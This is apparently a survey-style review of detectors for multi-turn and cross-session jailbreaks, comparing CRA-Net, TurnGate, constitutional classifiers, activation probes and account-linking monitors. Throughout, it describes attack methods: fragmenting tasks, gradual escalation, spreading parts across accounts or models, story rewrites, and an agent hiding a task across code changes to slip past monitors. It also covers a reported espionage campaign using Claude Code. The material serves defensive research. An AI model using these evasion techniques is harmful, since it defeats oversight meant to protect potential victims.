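A trained detector may recognise only the kinds of attack it has already met. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests this with CRA-Net, another GRU detector. At each turn, CRA-Net receives eight measurements, including the distance from the opening subject, the length of the reply and the chance that the reply is a refusal. Every conversation in the test has eight user prompts, so their number gives nothing away. The table shows CRA-Net's ROC-AUC for five kinds of attack, first with all five in the training data and then with that kind left out:

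| Kind of attack | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task into fragments | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Wearing down refusals | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Piecing together private information | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Setting up a role for the model | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Padding with harmless prompts | 0.97 | 0.64 |

When one type of attack was left out of training, CRA-Net still detected it as well as before only if it was the type that wears down refusals, probably because a falling refusal rate looks much the same whatever the subject. CRA-Net rated attacks that split a task into fragments as safer than benign conversations when it hadn't trained on them. It had not learned a general way to recognise these attacks, even though memory is supposed to be especially useful against them.

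CRA-Net was also sensitive to wording. Its ROC-AUC was 0.993 on an earlier set with three kinds of attack, but fell to 0.829 when the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to vary the phrasing and retrained the detector. A version trained to keep the kind of attack out of its memory scored 0.919 on both sets, so the drop was partly due to shortcuts the original had learned for each kind.

The researchers then ran CRA-Net on 750 attacks that they describe as human-written and 222 real benign chats, each with three user prompts. The detector still ranked most attacks above the benign chats, with an ROC-AUC of 0.919. But, as with GradSafe, the threshold from the synthetic conversations worked poorly on real ones, catching only 20.7% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1.8%.

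### Who built the tests?

The teams behind DeepContext and the Zscaler detector each assembled their own test sets:

| | DeepContext | Zscaler detector |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Six public collections, 35 attacks from each | 2,645 from existing collections, 3,211 generated |
| Benign conversations from real chatbot logs | 200 of 800 | 3,466 of 8,182 |
| Length | Median of seven turns for attacks and four for benign conversations | 278 long benign conversations, but no overall matching |
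| Kinds of attack missing from training | Unknown | Few, if any |

DeepContext's longer attacks gave it more chances to raise an alarm, and its memory could have let it learn to treat length itself as a warning sign. The problem is extreme in another collection, CoSafe. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* notes that in the version it uses, every attack has three user prompts and every other conversation has one, so a program can get a perfect score by counting prompts.

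At least two of the six attack collections used to test DeepContext also supplied training examples, although the researchers kept the test conversations out of the training data. The public collections they list make up 39% of the training set. The rest is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether it resembles the other four test collections.

Hu and colleagues describe their test set as out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data, but both sets include gradual escalation, context narrowing, prompt injection and single harmful prompts inserted into benign chats. They removed test conversations that exactly matched a training conversation or shared its first or last user prompt. This filter would not remove a test conversation generated from the same idea as a training conversation but worded differently.

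No independent team appears to have reproduced either result. Highflame offers a public demo of DeepContext, so others could test it on their own conversations, but they couldn't retrain it exactly without the proprietary data.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

The F1 scores of the Zscaler detector (0.94) and DeepContext (0.84) aren't directly comparable, because attacks made up 42% of the Zscaler test but only 21% of the DeepContext test. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, DeepContext's F1 would rise to about 0.88 with the Zscaler test's share of attacks. This estimate doesn't account for any difference in difficulty between the tests.

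Differences in difficulty between test sets can be much larger. Qwen3Guard's eight-billion-parameter version caught only 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext test. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a version less than a tenth of that size had an ROC-AUC of 0.992 on the synthetic conversations and 0.997 on the human-written attacks. The measures differ, but the smaller model is unlikely to be that much better, so the conversations in *Stateful Guardrails* were probably far easier to classify.

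Papers also define attacks differently. Hu and colleagues label a training conversation a jailbreak if the user manipulates the model into a harmful reply. SafeMTData labels a complete attack as positive even if the model refuses at the end. A detector that ignored failed attempts would do well under the first definition and lose recall under the second. *SpecGuard* compares its detector with four guard models on the same conversations and lists scores from other papers separately, only as context.

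## What is gained by reading the model's replies as well?

The Zscaler detector leaves out the model's latest reply so it can decide before the user receives an answer. A detector that waits for that reply has direct evidence of what the user is about to learn. Suppose someone asks a company's chatbot how the office is secured at night. The chatbot might mention locked doors and guards, or it might list the patrol times and name the door with the broken alarm. A detector that receives only prompts must give both cases the same score, although only the second reply would help a burglar.

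Replies matter especially in gradual escalation, where the harmful detail may appear there first. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, GradSafe received only the user's prompts and did no better than guessing at ranking successful Crescendo attacks.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back the whole reply until a detector has checked it makes honest users wait longer for the first word, but if the system shows the reply as the model writes it, the user may have read harmful text before the detector flags it. Timing matters even more for AI agents, whose output may be an instruction to send an email or delete a file, because the check has to finish before any software carries it out.

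*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) proposes a defence that checks both the prompt and the reply. Three checks can stop a prompt before it reaches the main model, and a fourth withholds the finished reply if it looks harmful. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) proposes a detector for agents that might leak passwords and similar credentials. It examines the model's activations and can stop the agent before it produces any output. The paper treats its evidence on leaks over several turns, which comes from only 50 synthetic conversations, as preliminary.

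### The turn at which to intervene

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a detector that checks each complete reply before the user receives it. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the current prompt and the candidate reply, then passes or blocks the reply.

TurnGate's target is the closure turn, the first turn at which the conversation, including the candidate reply, contains enough information for a capable person to carry out a harmful goal g:

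t* = the smallest t for which Suff(conversation up to turn t, g) = 1

Suff is 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 otherwise. If the information never becomes sufficient, t* is infinite and the detector should pass every reply.

Suppose a burglar needs the patrol times, the door with the broken alarm and the location of the safe, and the chatbot would reveal them at turns 1, 3 and 4. The closure turn is 4, when the burglar would have all three. Blocking that reply withholds the last piece, while blocking only a later one is too late. Blocking earlier would also stop the burglar, but it would interrupt a new security guard who asked the same first questions.

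If the burglar already knew where the safe was, the closure turn would be turn 3. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the right closure turn depends on what the attacker already knows and on which model judges sufficiency, so they treat their labels as estimates.

To get labelled examples, the researchers ran an attack program with 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The program chose each question based on the previous replies and backtracked when it made no progress. It stopped when a judging model rated the information sufficient, and that turn became the label. A second model checked the label and confirmed that the conversation had been insufficient one turn earlier. The researchers also generated conversations for 400 harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary. With 20 conversations per goal, the collection has 16,000 conversations.

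TurnGate is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained further in two stages. It first learned from the correct decision at each turn, with more weight on decisions where a mistake would be serious. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward. TurnGate was rewarded for passing replies before closure and blocking at closure, and penalized for passing the closing reply or blocking anything in a benign conversation.

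The penalty for blocking an attack too early shrinks as closure approaches. In one version, it is proportional to 1 − (turn blocked / closure turn), so if closure comes at turn 4, a block at turn 1 receives 75% of the full penalty and a block at turn 3 receives 25%. The training signal for each decision also includes a discounted share of later rewards, because an early decision affects what can happen afterwards.

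### How well TurnGate chose the moment

The main test used goals that were absent from training. The split implies 60 harmful and 60 harmless goals, with about 1,200 conversations of each kind. All the percentages for attacks below are shares of all attacks:

| Detector | Benign conversations interrupted | Attacks blocked at closure | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
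| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained with one label per conversation | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompts only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with replies | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of attacks in time, about half of them at the closure turn. It also interrupted one in six benign conversations, which would be far too many for a public chatbot. The benign conversations covered the same technical subjects as the attacks, so the rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, but the test didn't include any ordinary traffic.

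Reinforcement learning halved the number of missed attacks with almost no increase in false alarms. Shen and colleagues attribute this to more accurate timing, but about two-thirds of the additional attacks stopped were blocked too early. Blocking a real attack early doesn't inconvenience honest users, but it suggests that TurnGate sometimes responds to the subject or style of an attack rather than to the moment when the information becomes sufficient.

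The version trained with one label per conversation missed even fewer attacks but interrupted 39% of benign conversations. Labels for each turn therefore seem to help a detector wait before interrupting. But the table gives only one operating point for each detector, so it doesn't show which version would catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

TurnGate was also much less accurate on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version interrupted 26% of benign chemistry conversations, compared with 2.6% for the chemistry version. A tenfold increase in false alarms would matter a great deal to an operator, though the researchers call the decline moderate.

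### Does the reply itself explain the gain?

Every trained detector in the comparison received the replies, so the test doesn't show how well TurnGate would have done without them. The untrained language models did better with prompts alone. GPT-5.2 stopped 59% of attacks and interrupted 35% of benign conversations with prompts alone, a gap of 24 percentage points. With the replies, it stopped 21% and interrupted 17%, a gap of 4 points. The gap was also larger with prompts alone for the other two models tested without the replies.

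The instructions probably explain much of this result. The researchers asked the prompts-only version whether the requests together served a malicious purpose, but asked the version that also read replies whether the latest exchange produced harmful content. That is the wrong question if the last reply adds one innocent-looking piece to what the user already has, so replies help only if the detector considers their combined content.

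Some attacks were also less well hidden than the definition suggests. In the paper's example, the last prompt openly mentions a phishing site, so even a prompt-level detector would have had a clear clue. GPT-5.2 still let that attack through when it was given the model's replies as well.

### Checking a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's first classifiers scored prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade both filters by scattering a request across harmless material or by disguising the reply so that its meaning depended on the prompt.

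Cunningham and colleagues' solution is an exchange classifier, which scores the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. They expected this to help because the model often puts a scattered request back together when it starts to answer, and because the prompt can reveal what disguised words in the reply stand for.

The researchers gave the replies to the same classifier they used for prompts, rather than training a new kind. To compare the two designs, they paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions and produced answers with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's.

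| Design | Queries from testers | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts behind it are small. If the two designs were equally robust, and each query had the same chance of exposing a weakness, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also larger than the old reply classifier, so some of the improvement may come from size rather than context.

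The paper gives no separate result for multi-turn attacks. Its results support checking a reply together with its prompt, but they don't show how well the classifier detects gradual escalation.

### A cheap first stage

Running the exchange classifier on everything used 50% more computation than the separate classifiers. The final system therefore starts with a probe on the model's activations that takes little computation. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

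This arrangement used 3.5% as much computation as the separate classifiers. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that running the system adds about 1% more computation.

Training a probe to work on unfinished replies is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If two replies share an opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% risk for that opening, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

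Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to the places where the probe's score z is high. The weight of each position is

exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

If three positions score −3, −3 and 3, the last gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe can treat the first two as harmless with little penalty. The scores are also averages over 16 tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to cause an alarm.

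The original classifiers flagged 0.38% of live traffic, and the final system flagged 0.05%. Including the prompt with the reply doesn't explain most of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate design flagged only 0.073%. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real attacks, so none of these figures is strictly a false positive rate.

The system can still raise an alarm too late. In tests on recorded attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged any part of the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed, because an alarm near the end of a long reply might come after the user had read most of the harmful material.

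### Probes on long inputs and conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that score the input to Gemini before it replies. These probes use the model's internal processing of the conversation but can't use the reply. The tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security work.

A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, which works badly on long inputs. If 100 tokens in an input of one million score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless input. The probe that the researchers selected finds the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned are important. It would give this input a score of 5 if the harmful tokens were together.

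The table compares the two probes with a third, which keeps a running average and takes its highest value, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
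| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe was trained only on short inputs, but it nearly solved the problem with long ones, flagging 1.2% of benign long inputs. Training another probe directly on long inputs cost 22 times as much and gave similar overall accuracy.

The selected probe's miss rate was still about three times as high on multi-turn attacks as on short ones. Using the highest running average caught most of the multi-turn attacks but also flagged three-quarters of benign conversations, because taking a maximum produces false alarms.

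Training data may be part of the reason, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed in the paper are multi-turn attacks. The test was also small. Its percentages match 259 attacks and 61 benign conversations, so the selected probe flagged seven of the benign ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 12.

These results may also be too optimistic for attacks such as Crescendo. The synthetic attacks started with harmless or ambiguous prompts but became explicitly malicious by the end. An attack whose last prompt still looked harmless would give a probe less to detect.

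In conversations, *NeuroFilter* measures how the latest turn changed the model's internal state. It subtracts the activations after the previous turn from those after the current one and applies a probe to the difference.

### Attackers who adapt

Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against a live attack program that used the replies to choose its next question and tried another route when TurnGate blocked it. With five attempts allowed per round, the program succeeded on 26% of its goals after one round and on nearly 68% after five rounds.

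TurnGate still did better than the other defences tested. A method that asks a language model to identify the user's intention let through about 77% of attacks after five rounds. But the attack program was the same one that had generated TurnGate's training data. TurnGate reduced the success rate by less against a different attack method. An operator could limit the damage by restricting accounts after repeated blocks, but this would lock out some honest users.

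Human testers attacking Anthropic's final system could earn up to $35,000, so they had a strong incentive to adapt. They found one serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. None of their methods got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

At the rate for the separate classifiers, the testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in that many attempts. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The test may also have been harder than the first one, because Cunningham and colleagues gave the testers sample questions and marking guides, which improved their submissions.

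A method that works on all eight questions may exist even if paid testers don't find one. They found none against an earlier two-stage version, which had no probe, but experts outside the programme later found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifier was.

Kramár and colleagues ran a less demanding test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once as part of a story, without feedback from the detector. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A more complicated version of the attack that learned from failed attempts wasn't significantly more effective, so they dropped it. They conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports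 that a probe that had blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 adapted ones.

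## Can prompts sent in separate conversations be linked?

A detector that receives a whole conversation still has no access to the user's other conversations. In the earlier hotel example, the caller could ask a different clerk each question. A chatbot user can likewise start a new conversation for each part of a task, switch accounts, or send some parts to another company's model.

A conversation-level detector gives a conversation the same score whatever the user asked the day before, so the ceiling on prompt-level detection also applies to it when a jailbreak is spread across conversations. To do better, the provider has to link conversations, usually through the user's account.

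### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter on individual texts can close this gap. Their filter passes any text in a permitted set and replaces everything else with a refusal. They describe a harmful text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the parts and S is the way they fit together. If every part is permitted, a user who knows S can get each one in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. The functions that make up a piece of ransomware, for example, can each be harmless.

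In the most extreme case, the model can give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still extract a forbidden text by asking about one binary digit at a time, if the model follows the instructions and no filter blocks the questions. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 questions, which a simple usage limit would prevent.

The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that such attacks are easy. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know S and which parts to request. For instance, someone who gets a text one letter at a time learns nothing if choosing the letters requires already knowing the text. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

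### Limiting the leak

A later paper with the same lead author replaces perfect filtering with a limit on how much harmful information gets out. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the leak by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leak = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability the attacker gives that answer before using the model and p₁ the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is a leak of 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

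If the expected leak from one exchange is at most ε even in the worst case, the expected leak from k exchanges is at most kε plus a term for how the exchanges depend on one another. That term is zero in some cases, such as when the model's replies are deterministic.

One way to enforce the limit is to return the model's real reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where

t = ε / (largest expected leak from any single exchange)

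or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose that the provider will accept a total leak of 0.5 over 100 exchanges, so ε is 0.005, and that the worst single exchange would leak 0.5. Then t is 1%, and honest users would also get an empty reply 99% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general trade-off for any method that meets the limit. The cost is greatest for honest users who want to know much the same things as the attacker.

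The limit would be hard to apply. The provider would have to estimate the worst leak over all possible prompts and over everything an attacker might already believe. The guarantee depends on linking conversations too, because the provider would have to know when one person had used up k exchanges. Otherwise, an attacker with ten accounts could get ten times the permitted leak.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

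Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a defence that links conversations by account. They built a set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that Claude models refused and weak open models usually got wrong. In their attack, a weak model splits each question into parts, a stronger, protected model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers.

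GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best version of the splitting attack got 50.6% right, compared with 13.0% for Crescendo. But the gain depends on how strong the attacker's own model is. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, got 73% right by itself and did no better with GPT-5's help.

The parts were hard to detect one at a time. Llama Guard 3 had an ROC-AUC of only 0.60 when separating them from parts of questions that models normally answer, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

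The defence gives every prompt a score and keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history. Another classifier receives them together and labels the user as harmful or benign, and the system refuses all further requests from users it labels harmful. Keeping the 30 most recent prompts would be simpler, but an attacker could push out the evidence by sending 30 harmless ones. The table shows the ROC-AUC for two classifiers:

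| Text scored | Llama Guard 3, retrained | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt alone | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The larger, general model benefited much more, perhaps because it was better at inferring how the prompts were related. The method works only if harmful parts score higher than most of the user's other prompts, so perfectly disguised parts would never enter the buffer.

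False alarms remained a serious problem, with only 13% to 19% of flags correct at a threshold that caught 90% of attackers. Precision stayed about the same when the harmful share of an attacker's prompts fell from one in ten to one in 4,000, and Brown and colleagues present this as a strength of the buffer. But at one in 4,000, an attacker with a history of 400 prompts, the longest they describe, would usually have sent no harmful prompts. If the test used such histories, the detector could catch 90% of these attackers only by flagging nearly everyone.

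Giving a monitor a longer record is not enough by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites an experiment in which a software agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that received more history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicious changes accumulated caught it.

### Keeping a list of what the user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what a user has obtained rather than how suspicious each request looks. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present or absent. The system adds any new components to the user's permanent record.

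In the earlier burglar example, the three components are the patrol times, the door and the safe. A session that reveals the patrol times is (1, 0, 0), and a later one that reveals the door is (0, 1, 0). The combined list is (1, 1, 0), or two of the three components. Repeated questions and unrelated chats add nothing to the list, and unlike a decayed sum, it doesn't fade. The system flags the user when the list contains a chosen fraction of the components for any attack.

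Isak and Dressman tested whether separate sessions help attackers by giving nine models the same tasks in three ways, for a total of 1,080 runs. The tasks involved phishing and an improvised incendiary device, and an attack counted as successful if it met at least half of the scoring criteria. On average, 18.7% of attacks succeeded when everything was in one prompt, 26% when the task was spread over several turns, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

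They compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and with a compression detector, which gives a language model the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attack components. The compression method comes from Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*. The test had 336 cases, and the reported percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 benign cases:

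| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| Compression | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) |

Linking sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than compression did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detector that judged sessions separately caught almost half the attacks, which means many of them included at least one session that looked suspicious by itself.

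Magnet's false positive rate would be a problem in a real service. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. That share might be somewhat higher in practice, because the benign cases included failed attacks as well as WildChat conversations.

Magnet can also detect only attacks whose components an expert has listed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests that such lists may be hard to write. It splits 253 harmful agent tasks so that no part contains both the capability and the specific details that make the task harmful. A list would have to cover many ways of dividing the same task.

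### Several accounts, or several people

Brown and colleagues' buffer and Magnet both fail if the attacker uses a new account for each part. Brown and colleagues point out that opening accounts takes time and money and may leave unusual patterns. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address, but haven't tested this.

A provider can also look for related activity without first deciding which accounts belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that examines many agents' conversations at once. The researchers split cyberattacks across several accounts and hid them in a large amount of simulated benign coding work. These attacks evaded standard monitors much more often than earlier splitting attacks did, but the paper reports that the new monitor can find them in real time.

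Even a provider that can see every conversation on its service can't observe what users do with the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines a case in which the same visible traffic could come from strangers or from people who pool their answers. For example, three students taking the same course might ask the same related questions as three accomplices who plan to combine the answers. A detector that receives only this traffic has to treat both groups alike.

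Using models from different companies creates a similar gap, since each company has only part of the record. In the final step of Brown and colleagues' attack, the attacker combines the answers on their own computer, which no provider can monitor.

### How Anthropic found a divided attack

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software divided attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, kept track of the overall plan, and combined the results from many sessions. The operators also claimed to be employees of legitimate security companies testing defences.

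Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second. Over the ten days after detection, investigators worked out its extent, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

The case shows that a provider can uncover a divided attack from its pattern of use, but this one was detected only after the campaign was under way. An attacker who needed a few answers over several weeks wouldn't send such a conspicuous volume of requests. The report also gives little detail about how investigators connected the activity. Brown and colleagues cite the case as evidence that acting against accounts is feasible, but note that Anthropic doesn't specify how the group divided its work among those accounts.

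### What linking costs honest users

Linking requires the provider to keep information about users after their conversations end. Brown and colleagues' buffer stores up to 30 suspicious-looking prompts per user, without the conversations that might explain them. Magnet could in principle keep only its list of components and delete the text. That would be less intrusive, but a record that someone has obtained most of the components of a weapon could still be very damaging, and a reviewer couldn't check whether the record was fair without the text.

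A permanent list also makes an honest user more likely to be flagged the longer they use the service. Suppose an attack has four components, the system flags anyone who has supplied at least three, and each honest session has an independent 1% chance of supplying each component. The chance of a false flag is then about 0.3% after ten sessions and about 53% after 100. Isak and Dressman found that adding benign sessions to attacks made little difference to Magnet's F1, but that experiment doesn't show how often honest users with long histories would be flagged.

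Shared accounts speed up this process. Twenty colleagues using one account would reach 100 sessions after five each, and the system would combine their work as if it came from one person. A chemist, a safety officer and a novelist at the same publisher could together appear to be assembling something none of them wanted. Deleting old entries would reduce the problem, but a patient attacker could wait for them to expire.

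A false alarm is also worse for the user than under THRD, because Brown and colleagues' system blocks the whole account instead of ending one conversation.

Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to create by verifying identities or payments more strictly, perhaps with checks like those banks use. Such checks would make linking more reliable, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* notes that they reduce users' access and privacy. People who lack the right documents, or who have good reasons to stay anonymous, could lose the service. Accomplices with genuine identities could still pass the checks and pool their answers.
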